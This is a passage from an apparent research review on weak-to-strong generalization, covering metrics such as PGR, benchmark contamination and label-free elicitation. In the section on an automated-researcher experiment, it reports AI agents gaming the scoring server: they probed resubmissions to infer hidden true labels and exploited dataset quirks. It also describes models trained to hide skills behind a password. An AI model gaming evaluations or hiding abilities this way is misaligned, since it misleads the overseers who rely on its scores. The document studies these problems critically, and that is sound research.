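The PGR doesn't show this, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the zero-shot model 40%, the student 35% and the ceiling model 60%. The PGR is 15/40, or about 0.38, which looks like moderate success, even though the student trained on the supervisor's labels did worse than the zero-shot model. Something similar could happen if human supervisors rated a system on a task it could already do better than they could.

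### A vision test without labelled pretraining

In the ImageNet experiment by Burns and colleagues, the strong models had never been trained on labels for the task. They were vision models trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers trained linear probes on the DINO models' frozen activations to predict those labels. The ceilings were probes trained on the true labels. The test used another 10,000 photographs.

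| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The standard error of each score is about half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain these gains. The ViT-B/8 student improved on AlexNet by more points than the ResNet-50 student did, but its PGR is lower because its gap was 18.3 points, compared with 7.1 for the ResNet-50 student.

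The experiment separates the effect of the weak labels from that of earlier exposure much better than the language tasks do. A DINO model learns no object names in pretraining, so nobody can prompt it for them. The student learned which name goes with which kind of picture only from AlexNet's labels, yet it named the pictures more accurately than AlexNet did. This is good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels from any other source.

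It is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because ImageNet's classes are human categories. People chose classes that they can tell apart by looking, and took and selected photographs that show them. A model that learns which pictures look alike will probably form many of the same groups without labels, so training on the labels mostly teaches it the groups' names. Whether a program contains a hidden backdoor may be much less prominent in a model's activations.

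Using linear probes narrows the test further, because it doesn't show whether weak labels could bring out knowledge that a probe can't reach. The test also has no comparison group. To measure how much exposure inflates a PGR, researchers would need a similar vision model that had seen labels in pretraining.

### How much pretraining the effect needs

Another approach is to vary how much pretraining the strong model gets. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) does this in a mathematical model and with partly trained language models.

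In their mathematical model, each example is a list of *d* numbers, and the right answer depends on only one direction in this *d*-dimensional space, which a model has to find to do the task. When *d* is large, a random guess is almost at right angles to that direction and so contains almost no information about it. They represent pretraining with principal component analysis, which needs no labels and finds the direction in which the data varies most. This gives the model a head start if that direction is close to the true one.

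Without the head start, the ceiling model starts from a random direction. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that such a model learns almost nothing from true labels if the task is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to *d*. It therefore performs worse than the weak supervisor, which is assumed to know something about the task. The gap between them is then negative, so the PGR no longer measures success.

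With a good enough start, the weak labels pull the student towards the truth. If *D* is the student's distance from the true direction,

pull towards the truth ≥ μD² − φD

Here μ is the strength of the pull that true labels would exert, and φ bounds how much the supervisor's errors distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive when D is greater than φ/μ. The inequality holds only in a region around the truth, and the main theorem states that a student that starts inside this region will very probably stay there. The theorem also bounds the student's expected squared distance from the truth, and this bound approaches a floor of 2φ²/μ², plus a term that depends on the size of the training steps.

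So the student should end up closer to the truth than any supervisor outside the region, but the theorem can't guarantee an improvement on a supervisor inside it. The weak labels exert no pull at the supervisor's own position, where the inequality becomes 0 ≥ μD² − φD, so the supervisor is at most φ/μ from the truth. Its squared distance is then at most φ²/μ², while the student's floor is at least twice that.

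In the paper's simulations, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Students that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 or more did much better, although with long training their errors gradually rose towards the supervisor's level. But a student at 0.7 was already closer to the truth than its supervisor before it saw any weak labels, the same problem as in the invented scores earlier. In a more informative simulation, a student that started slightly worse than the supervisor finished better than it when the learning rate was right, so the weak labels must have helped.

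For the language-model experiments, Yao and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models of about a billion parameters as supervisors. The tasks were to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Each student trained once through 4,000 examples with weak labels, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

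In these experiments, a large model needed only a little pretraining to beat a small supervisor. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to do so, but accuracy rose as pretraining went on and eventually levelled off. For Pythia, students from roughly the first 15 checkpoints failed. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start, so the 15th comes at step 4,000 of 143,000, or about 3% of the way through pretraining.

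The paper also measured how well a linear probe trained on true labels could separate good responses from bad ones at each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the probe's accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, it explained 90%, while the model's pretraining loss explained only 26%. For OLMo on the helpfulness data, the two explained about the same amount. Students seem to do best when pretraining has already separated good responses from bad ones.

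These results don't isolate exposure to the task. An early checkpoint has been trained on fewer human opinions about helpful and harmful behaviour, but also on less of everything else, including basic grammar, so it may fail because it can't yet parse the responses. To isolate exposure, researchers would have to keep the amount of pretraining the same and change only its content.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalization, which is too strong as a general claim. They cite several theoretical papers in which a larger student trained from random initialization beats its supervisor, helped by early stopping or limits on how closely it can fit the labels. They limit their own claim to language models, where the checkpoints support it.

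### How common exposure is now

Researchers who repeat the experiment today usually start from open models, some of which have memorized test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint, tested four recent base models (pretrained only) on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could continue generating text after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model then wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, and none of this had been in the input.

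Three of the benchmarks were also among the 22 language datasets from 2023. The test found no leaked HellaSwag or PIQA items in any of the four models. It found no leaked OpenBookQA items in three of them, but the fourth, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85.4% of the test set. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, the school maths problems that Shi and colleagues used, while the other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%.

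When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. The model could probably have answered many of those questions without the leak, so the lower score understates its real ability. If this model were the strong student, both the student and the ceiling might score close to 100% on OpenBookQA with very little help from their labels.

A model with a result of 0% may still have had some exposure. The test required a word-for-word match apart from spacing and capital letters, so it would miss paraphrases, and a model can remember an answer without reciting the whole question. Four models are too few to support the title's claim about a trend, but they show that exposure can differ greatly between models of the same generation. A PGR on a public benchmark may therefore depend heavily on which model the researchers picked.

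Checking a model before finetuning may not be enough. In the January 2026 preprint *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim added test items to the training data of four small models. They pretrained each model on a further 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion included five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a set of programming problems. A clean version left them out.

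The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test items appeared in their training data, but by the end of the extra pretraining their advantage had almost disappeared. It came back when the researchers finetuned the contaminated and uncontaminated models on separate, clean training examples. The contaminated model then led by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every comparison, and by about 4 points in one. After supervised finetuning, the kind of training that weak-to-strong experiments use, the advantage appeared on the contaminated benchmark but not on a similar one that the model hadn't seen. It was also larger for larger models.

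In a weak-to-strong experiment, this would favour the strong model over its supervisor, and an advantage of a few points can change the PGR greatly. In the runs by Goel and colleagues, the student closed 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.46. If leaked items had added three points to the student and the ceiling but nothing to the supervisor, the PGR without them would have been 0.3/4.1, or about 0.07. Nothing indicates that this happened in those runs, but the PGR alone couldn't rule it out.

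Pretraining exposure could also lower the PGR. Kocyigit and Yildirim finetuned their models on correct solutions, as researchers do with a ceiling model. Flawed weak labels might bring back fewer of the memorized answers, and exposure would then raise the ceiling's score more than the student's. The error ranges Kocyigit and Yildirim report leave out variation between training runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

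### Controlling what the model has seen

Using questions written after a model's training data was collected would remove the memorized items, but not the form of exposure that worries Burns and colleagues most. A new set of simple science questions would still test a skill that the model had learned from people's answers to older ones.

The method of Kocyigit and Yildirim could be adapted to measure the effect of leaked items directly. Researchers could take the clean and contaminated versions of the same model, train a student and a ceiling from each, and use the same weak labels for both students. Any consistent difference in PGR would come from the leaked items.

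Testing latent knowledge requires a different design, because the model must know something its training text never states. Researchers could invent a set of chemicals and write thousands of lab reports recording which mixtures exploded, without ever giving the rule behind the explosions. They would pretrain one model on the reports alone and another on the same reports plus questions and answers about which mixtures are dangerous. A weak supervisor would then label new mixtures for both. If the two models had similar ceilings but the reports-only model recovered much less of its gap, today's PGRs would probably overestimate how much of the gap superhuman systems would recover.

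## Whether a closed gap shows elicitation or learning

A strong student can reach a high PGR either because the weak labels brought out an ability it already had or because it learned something new from them. The PGR can be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the strong model's performance before training on the weak labels.

### What the weak labels added

The simplest check is to compare the student with the zero-shot baseline. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model 78% zero-shot, the student 80% and the ceiling 85%.

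PGR = (80 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.80

share of the gap open to prompting = (78 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.72

share of the rest recovered with weak labels = (80 − 78) / (85 − 78) ≈ 0.29

The student closed four-fifths of the gap, but prompting the strong model without training would have closed most of it. Training on the weak labels added two of the seven points that remained between the zero-shot score and the ceiling. If a student ends up below its zero-shot score, as some of the chess students did, this fraction is negative even if the PGR is positive.

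These figures show how much the labels added to the score, but the two extra points could still come from knowledge the model already had and the prompt failed to bring out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, finetuning worked best, while few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt) and prefilling (starting the model's answer for it) both worked reasonably well. A zero-shot score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what a model can do.

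Several other baselines help to fill in the picture.

| Score | What the strong model gets |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A prompt |
| Few-shot with random labels | The format of the task, but no information about the answers |
| Label-free training | Many questions without answers |
| Few true labels | A handful of correct answers |
| Student | Thousands of weak labels |
| Ceiling | Thousands of true labels |

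If the strong model in the example reached 81% with label-free training, the PGR would still be 0.80, even though training on the weak labels had worked slightly less well than training without labels.

### A handful of examples

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their language tasks. For most model sizes, zero-shot prompts and prompts with five correctly labelled examples both did poorly. But for the largest models, the five-example prompts were competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five answers can't teach a model much science or common sense, so on those tasks most of the ceiling probably comes from knowledge the model already had.

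When given five examples with the weak supervisor's labels, the models did worse than with true labels, but the largest matched or beat students finetuned on the full set of weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than either.

This suggests another reason why PGR rose with student size on the language tasks. Larger students may recover more of the gap because their existing abilities are easier to elicit, not because they are better at detecting their supervisor's mistakes.

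*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured how many true labels it takes to elicit knowledge from models of different sizes on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects. Even 1,024 correctly labelled examples did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, while 256 were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten.

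Ten examples can't cover dozens of subjects, so GPT-4o-mini must have had nearly all of that knowledge already. It had also been through OpenAI's post-training, which may have made the knowledge easier to bring out. Mallen and Belrose therefore treat the trend with size as weak evidence.

Another of their experiments separates two effects of labels, identifying the task and teaching the model what to answer. Adding two solved examples to every prompt during finetuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same labelling budget. It hardly mattered whether the answers in those examples were right, so the examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of task it was doing. But the accuracy of the finetuning labels mattered a great deal. If finetuning also only identified the task, wrong labels should have been nearly as useful as correct ones. The model must also have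 been learning from the correct labels or copying the wrong ones.

The ceiling can keep rising long after the first few examples. On three commonsense datasets, the best accuracy Mallen and Belrose got rose from 84% with a budget for about 1,000 true labels to 88% with a budget for about 4,000. The extra labels may have taught the model something new or brought out knowledge that was harder to reach.

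### Training without any labels

Wen and colleagues removed the supervisor altogether. Their label-free method, internal coherence maximization, gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Without a penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by giving every example the same label. α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

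The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels. It then repeats three steps.

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the current labels.
2. Fix any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then finetune the model on the labels it produced. Starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, so the initial labels can't explain the results.

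| Training labels | School maths solutions | Common misconceptions | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | about 48% | about 60% | not given |
| The model's own | 77.0% | 90.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o's | 75.1% | 81.9% | 77.0% |
| True labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 80.5% |

On the first two tasks, training without labels produced about 96% of the improvement that training on true labels did. A researcher who relied on the poor zero-shot scores would have wrongly concluded that the true labels had taught the models a great deal.

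Training the strong model on GPT-4o's labels gave worse results than training it on its own, by nine points on the misconceptions task. An outside supervisor, even a capable one, can therefore make a strong model worse than it would have been without one. Label-free training is a demanding baseline for weak-to-strong methods, and a student that does no better than this baseline has gained nothing from its supervisor.

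The models may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Wen and colleagues reply that zero-shot scores were close to guessing, that they had changed the questions' format, and that their Llama models are less affected by leaked test data than some others. The low zero-shot scores are not very reassuring, because Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage from memorized test items can disappear and then return after finetuning. Wen and colleagues' best evidence is a test on private data that was not in the model's pretraining.

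In that test, they trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge which of two assistant responses was better. Training on 5,000 pairs without labels beat training on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but training on 5,000 human labels did better still. Its advantage was clearest on two of the hardest test sets, where most of the models were close to guessing but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% with 5,000 human labels.

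Wen and colleagues explain this by saying that label-free methods can't go beyond a model's existing abilities. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned from the human labels what the raters wanted. In the poem task described earlier, for example, a model can already tell whether a poem mentions the sun, so it would learn from the labels what counts as "better" without gaining a new skill. Even flawed labels could be enough for that, which is an advantage of weak supervision over no supervision.

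*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why label-free methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which sets of answers are likely, and favours the set that is most probable as a whole. The prior prevents overfitting, and the theory's guarantee is stronger the closer the prior is to the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is the best prior available because it learned from the largest sample. On this account, label-free training should work well where the pretrained model is already roughly right, but could settle on consistent but wrong answers where it isn't.

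### Letting the student use its own answers

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* combines the two sources of labels. It trains the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, called P(IK), for "I know". The training examples come from other datasets with true labels, and a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly and unknown if it doesn't.

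When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label averaged with the labels of similar questions. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets, for a 14-billion-parameter student and a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Plain student | 88.1% (45%) | 80.9% (18%) | 81.4% (21%) |
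| Selective method without P(IK) | 89.9% (63%) | 82.3% (31%) | 81.4% (21%) |
| Full selective method | 90.6% (71%) | 83.4% (41%) | 83.9% (45%) |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The full method beat plain finetuning on all three datasets. On CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense, the whole improvement depended on P(IK), the student's judgement of what it knew. On SciQ and BoolQ, more than half of the improvement remained without P(IK).

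The selective student's accuracy also still depended heavily on the supervisor. It fell to 83.3% on SciQ, 68.6% on BoolQ and 75.1% on CosmosQA when GPT-2 was the supervisor instead. The strong model was the same, so a worse supervisor should have made less difference if the accuracy had come mostly from the strong model's own answers. Either the model could already answer fewer of the questions than its ceiling suggests, or P(IK) failed to identify many of the ones it could.

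P(IK) may partly reflect whether a proposed answer looks right, not just whether the model knows how to judge it. In the paper's examples from SciQ, the model has to judge a proposed answer. The three with high P(IK) are all correct, such as "cancer" for the disease that results from an unregulated cell cycle. The three with low P(IK) are all near misses, such as "acid snow" where the answer is acid rain. But a model that was sure "acid snow" was wrong would know how to judge that item, so it should get a high P(IK). These six examples are only weak evidence.

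### Does the ceiling elicit or teach?

Training on true labels can also either elicit knowledge or teach it, so the distance between the student and the ceiling is ambiguous. In the worked example, the student scores 80% and the ceiling 85%, and the PGR is 0.80 whatever explains the remaining five points. If the strong model reached 84% after ten true labels, it almost certainly had the knowledge already, and weak supervision failed to elicit some of it. If it was at 80% after ten labels and needed thousands more to reach 85%, the last five points might be new learning, and weak supervision may have elicited all the knowledge the model already had.

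This matters for EleutherAI's suggestion that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows. If so, most of the remaining gap to the ceiling must come from what the ceiling model learned from true labels.

One of EleutherAI's experiments is consistent with this idea. The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the strong model then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement. But if the student had learned some of its supervisor's mistakes, relabelling would have copied them into the new labels, so the experiment can't rule out that the strong model had knowledge that training hadn't elicited.

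Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct measure of how much a model learns in finetuning. It starts from the model's loss on a label, which is the number of bits needed to record the label using the model's predictions. A correct label to which the model gave a 50% chance costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave a 90% chance costs about 0.15 bits. The excess description length, or EDL, is

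EDL = sum over training examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per label, the same as guessing, and finish at 0.3 bits. The first model's loss falls in a straight line over the first 20 examples and then stays level. Over those 20 examples, its loss averages 0.35 bits above its final level, so its EDL is 7 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is 350 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information from the labels.

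Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to produce a large improvement from few bits, with each additional example contributing less. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model has to see several parts of a skill before it can use them together. They report that first teaching models a relevant skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed on a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what a model already knows, because the researchers changed that knowledge themselves.

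*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and to tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It finds that a single example can sometimes elicit a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many parameters training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully finetuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, which is far too little to store a new body of knowledge. Tens of thousands can hold much more, so the later part of the improvement is less certain to be elicitation.

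EDL depends on the training method, and a model that learns the answer format can look as if it is learning the skill. EDL also assumes that the training and test labels come from the same source. A weak-to-strong student is trained on its supervisor's labels and tested on true ones, so some of the bits it learns describe the supervisor's mistakes. EDL is therefore easier to interpret for the ceiling model, which is trained on true labels. A low EDL there would show that the strong model already had most of the ability, and that a student well below the ceiling was leaving some of it unused.

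### Is elicitation enough?

One response is that Burns and colleagues were aiming for elicitation from the start. If a system can tell that its code contains a backdoor, people need it to report the backdoor. If it can't tell, they have a different problem, which better use of flawed labels probably won't solve. On this view, a high zero-shot score is good news because it means alignment needs less supervision than people feared.

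If training elicits knowledge the model already has, a few examples should be enough, larger models should need fewer, and label-free training should come close to the ceiling. These methods should also fail where the model lacks the knowledge. The results on exam questions, school maths and common misconceptions fit these predictions well. The 2023 reward-modelling results fit less well, because the students recovered so little of the gap. The models may not have known what raters preferred, or weak labels may have been a poor way to elicit that knowledge.

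Skeptics accept the aim but doubt that today's tasks test it. On questions people can answer, the truth and what a well-informed person would say are nearly always the same, so a model that only predicted that person's answers, like the human simulator described earlier, would get full marks. They expect the same methods to do worse when truth is not the most obvious pattern in the data.

Canavan and colleagues found such failures. Besides the tests with stated opinions and political statements described earlier, they trained some methods on computer commands of which 99% or even 100% were safe, as a real security team might have to. They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements to see whether a method would be confident about the first and unsure about the second. Every existing method they evaluated did significantly worse on datasets like these than on ordinary benchmarks,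 and combining methods helped only partly.

Their evidence against Wen and colleagues' method is indirect because they tested a similar method that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels the examples in its own prompt. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. Some of the failures also resemble the poem problem, where the model finds a real pattern but not the one people wanted. Weak labels might correct this, since even a mediocre supervisor can show that the task is about factual accuracy rather than politics.

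The best evidence for the optimistic view is the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, where models trained without labels scored far above the human annotators' 60%. But bloggers often mention their gender, so the pretraining data probably contained many posts that paired an author's writing with their gender, even if few readers could use that information. Nobody will have written down the equivalent information for backdoors that only a superhuman system can recognise.

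The result on misconceptions has a similar limit. It shows that a model can give the true answer instead of a popular mistake, but experts had already published the true answers. The AlexNet experiment avoids written answers, but people can still recognize its categories by sight.

The first view seems right about what alignment needs, and the second seems right that the existing tests can show little. Researchers could use the blog data to test the disagreement further with little extra work. Five annotators labelled the same 100 pairs of test posts, so researchers could pick out the pairs, perhaps 40, that most annotators got wrong. If the label-free model's accuracy on those pairs were close to its usual 80%, it would clearly not be reproducing human impressions. If its accuracy fell well below 50%, the model would be making many of the same mistakes as people, and its high average would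 come mainly from the pairs that people also find easy.

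## Whether a high score carries over to cases without true labels

Researchers can only measure PGR on tasks with true labels, so they can't directly test whether a method would work on tasks without them. But they can develop a method on some tasks, apply it to others, and use the new tasks' true labels only to grade the result. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on tasks that nobody can grade.

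### Searching for a high PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment from April 2026 in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better, much like the reward-modelling task on which the 2023 students did worst.

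Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best PGR was 0.97.

The agents had no true labels. They could send their predictions for the test questions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to measure how well the chosen method performs.

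The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best score will be about 2.6 points too high. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten points, this adds 0.26 to the PGR. Real methods share the same test questions, so their errors aren't independent and the effect is usually smaller. But some agents increased the effect by trying many random seeds, keeping the luckiest model and using it to train the next one.

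The score can also reveal the true labels. If an agent changes one answer and resubmits, the PGR rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. On a yes-or-no test of *n* questions,

change in PGR = ±1 / (n × gap)

With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, which is easy to see. Some agents used this to find the labels of the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

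Other agents found ways to score well without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. On a maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a coding task, they could run the programs and see which ones worked. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) counts every correct answer the same, whether it came from the strong model's knowledge, a quirk of the dataset or a leaked label. A student can therefore reach the ceiling score in ways that would be useless to a human supervisor.

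### Applying the methods elsewhere

The researchers took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's zero-shot judgements, which were much weaker on that task.

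The PGR of 0.94 on maths is good evidence that the best method wasn't just a lucky pick, since luck on the chat questions wouldn't help with maths. The 0.47 is still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. But a method with a PGR of 0.97 on one task could score anywhere from 0.47 to 0.94 on the next, and the ceiling on the first task doesn't help predict where in that range it will fall.

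Each task also had a second test set, from a different source or with harder questions, but it didn't always expose methods that relied on quirks of the data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that some methods exploited patterns in the maths and coding data and still did well on the second test set, because it contained the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

The hardest test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data. The method improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so this trial doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

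The reason for the failure is informative. The method corrects weak labels in four steps.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example.
3. Combine the two opinions using Bayes' rule, and train the student on the result.
4. Repeat with the student's opinion in place of the untrained model's.

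Suppose the supervisor prefers response B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. If the strong model gives A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the method changes the label to A. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is about 0.42 and the supervisor's label stands. On Anthropic's data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, since they only tried making the model choose A or B in a single token. That may be right, but a developer without true labels would have had trouble discovering that the method had stopped helping.

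The 2023 experiments also relied on repeated checks against true labels. Each remedy that Burns and colleagues tried helped mainly on one kind of task, and they needed true labels to find out which remedy suited which task. Someone facing a new task without true labels would have to guess which remedy to use.

Holding back some tasks, as they did, is still worthwhile because it removes most of the bias from selecting the top scorers. But it can't make the tasks representative of those without true labels, because somebody already has the answers to every task that researchers hold back.

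### Two ceilings for one student

When the test data differs from the training data, the ceiling can reasonably be the strong model trained on true labels from either the original dataset or the new one. The reward-model study *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports both ceilings, so readers can separate the drop in performance due to weak labels from the drop due to moving to new data.

The study used three datasets about helpful responses and three about harmless ones. The researchers trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on the other two in the same group. With two families of models, this gave 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on new data. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal activations move away from those of the original pretrained model.

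They split the student's shortfall on new data into two parts:

shortfall = (new-data ceiling − original-data ceiling) + (original-data ceiling − student)

All three scores come from the new test set. The first part is the loss from training the strong model on a different dataset, even with true labels. The second is the additional loss from training it on weak labels. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

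| Method | Shortfall on familiar data | Shortfall on new data | Part due to different training data | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

ANCHOR students slightly passed the ceiling on average when tested on familiar data, but fell more than five points short on new data. About 96% of that shortfall would have remained if they had been trained on true labels from the original dataset.

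The choice of ceiling can completely change the PGR. One Llama student was trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset and tested on another, Anthropic Helpful.

| | Score on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.96% |
| Student (ANCHOR) | 61.15% |
| Ceiling trained on HelpSteer3 | 60.98% |
| Ceiling trained on Anthropic Helpful | 72.64% |

The student's PGR is 8.19 / 8.02, or 1.02, with the first ceiling, so training on weak labels instead of true ones did not hurt its performance in this case. With the second ceiling, its PGR is 8.19 / 19.68, or 0.42, so the student is still far from what the strong model could do on this test.

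In human supervision, the original dataset would be work that people can judge, and the new one would be work they can't. Better labelling could at best provide true labels for the work people can judge, so it could achieve no more than the original-data ceiling. Training the new-data ceiling would require answers that nobody has. If the pattern in the table held for human supervision, a student could close the whole gap that researchers can measure and still have most of its shortfall from the new-data ceiling left.

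The 5.22 points are only a rough guide to how large that shortfall would be. The datasets differ in the length and style of their conversations and in what counts as the better response. For instance, one takes its preferences from GPT-4's scores and another from comparisons of how safe two responses are. A model could therefore lose points by correctly applying one dataset's standard to another. People supervising harder work of the same kind might keep the same standard, but the work could differ more from their training examples than these datasets differ from one another.

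The results behind the average of 0.23 also varied widely. The ANCHOR student beat the model trained on true labels from the same dataset in 11 of the 24 tests and did worse in 12, with differences ranging from 5.24 points better to 4.75 points worse. Weak labels lowered scores only slightly on average, partly because large gains and losses cancelled out, so a developer with only one task could still see a large loss.

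A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its supervisor on new data, Anthropic Helpful, but had a PGR of about 2.5. The supervisor scored 59.43%, the student 56.82% and the ceiling model trained on the original data 58.40%. Because the student and the ceiling both scored below the supervisor, both differences in the PGR formula were negative and their ratio was positive. On HelpSteer3 itself, the same student had gained a third of a point over its supervisor.

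A reward model also has to work when developers use it to choose responses or train an assistant, which is harder than ranking a fixed set of pairs. In a small test, a Llama model trained with ANCHOR on familiar data ranked 77% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four responses only 55% of the time (guessing would get 25%). Trained on HelpSteer3 data instead, the model ranked 72% of pairs correctly and picked the best response 49% of the time. Reinforcement learning is an even harder test, because the assistant can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues list this as something future work should check.

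### Answers that a machine can check

A machine can sometimes check an answer that people can't. Mathematics is the clearest case, since AI systems now write long proofs that few people can check, including some that solve open problems. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written as code.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. A model writes each step twice, once in words and once in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean checks the steps in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the rest are labelled incorrect. A second model tries to filter out failures caused by the Lean code rather than the mathematics. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and no person labelled any of them.

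Researchers could use labels like these to train a ceiling on proofs that most human supervisors couldn't assess. A small model, or people without much mathematical training, would label the same proofs for the student, and Lean would provide the true labels for the test. LeanPRM has no weak supervisor, so it doesn't measure weak-to-strong generalization, but it shows that models can learn from the labels. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the same model trained on an older set of human-labelled maths solutions on four of five benchmarks. It scored 9.7 points higher on Hard2Verify, one of the four, and 8.1 points lower on the fifth benchmark. The two training sets contain different problems, so the source of the labels isn't the only difference between them.

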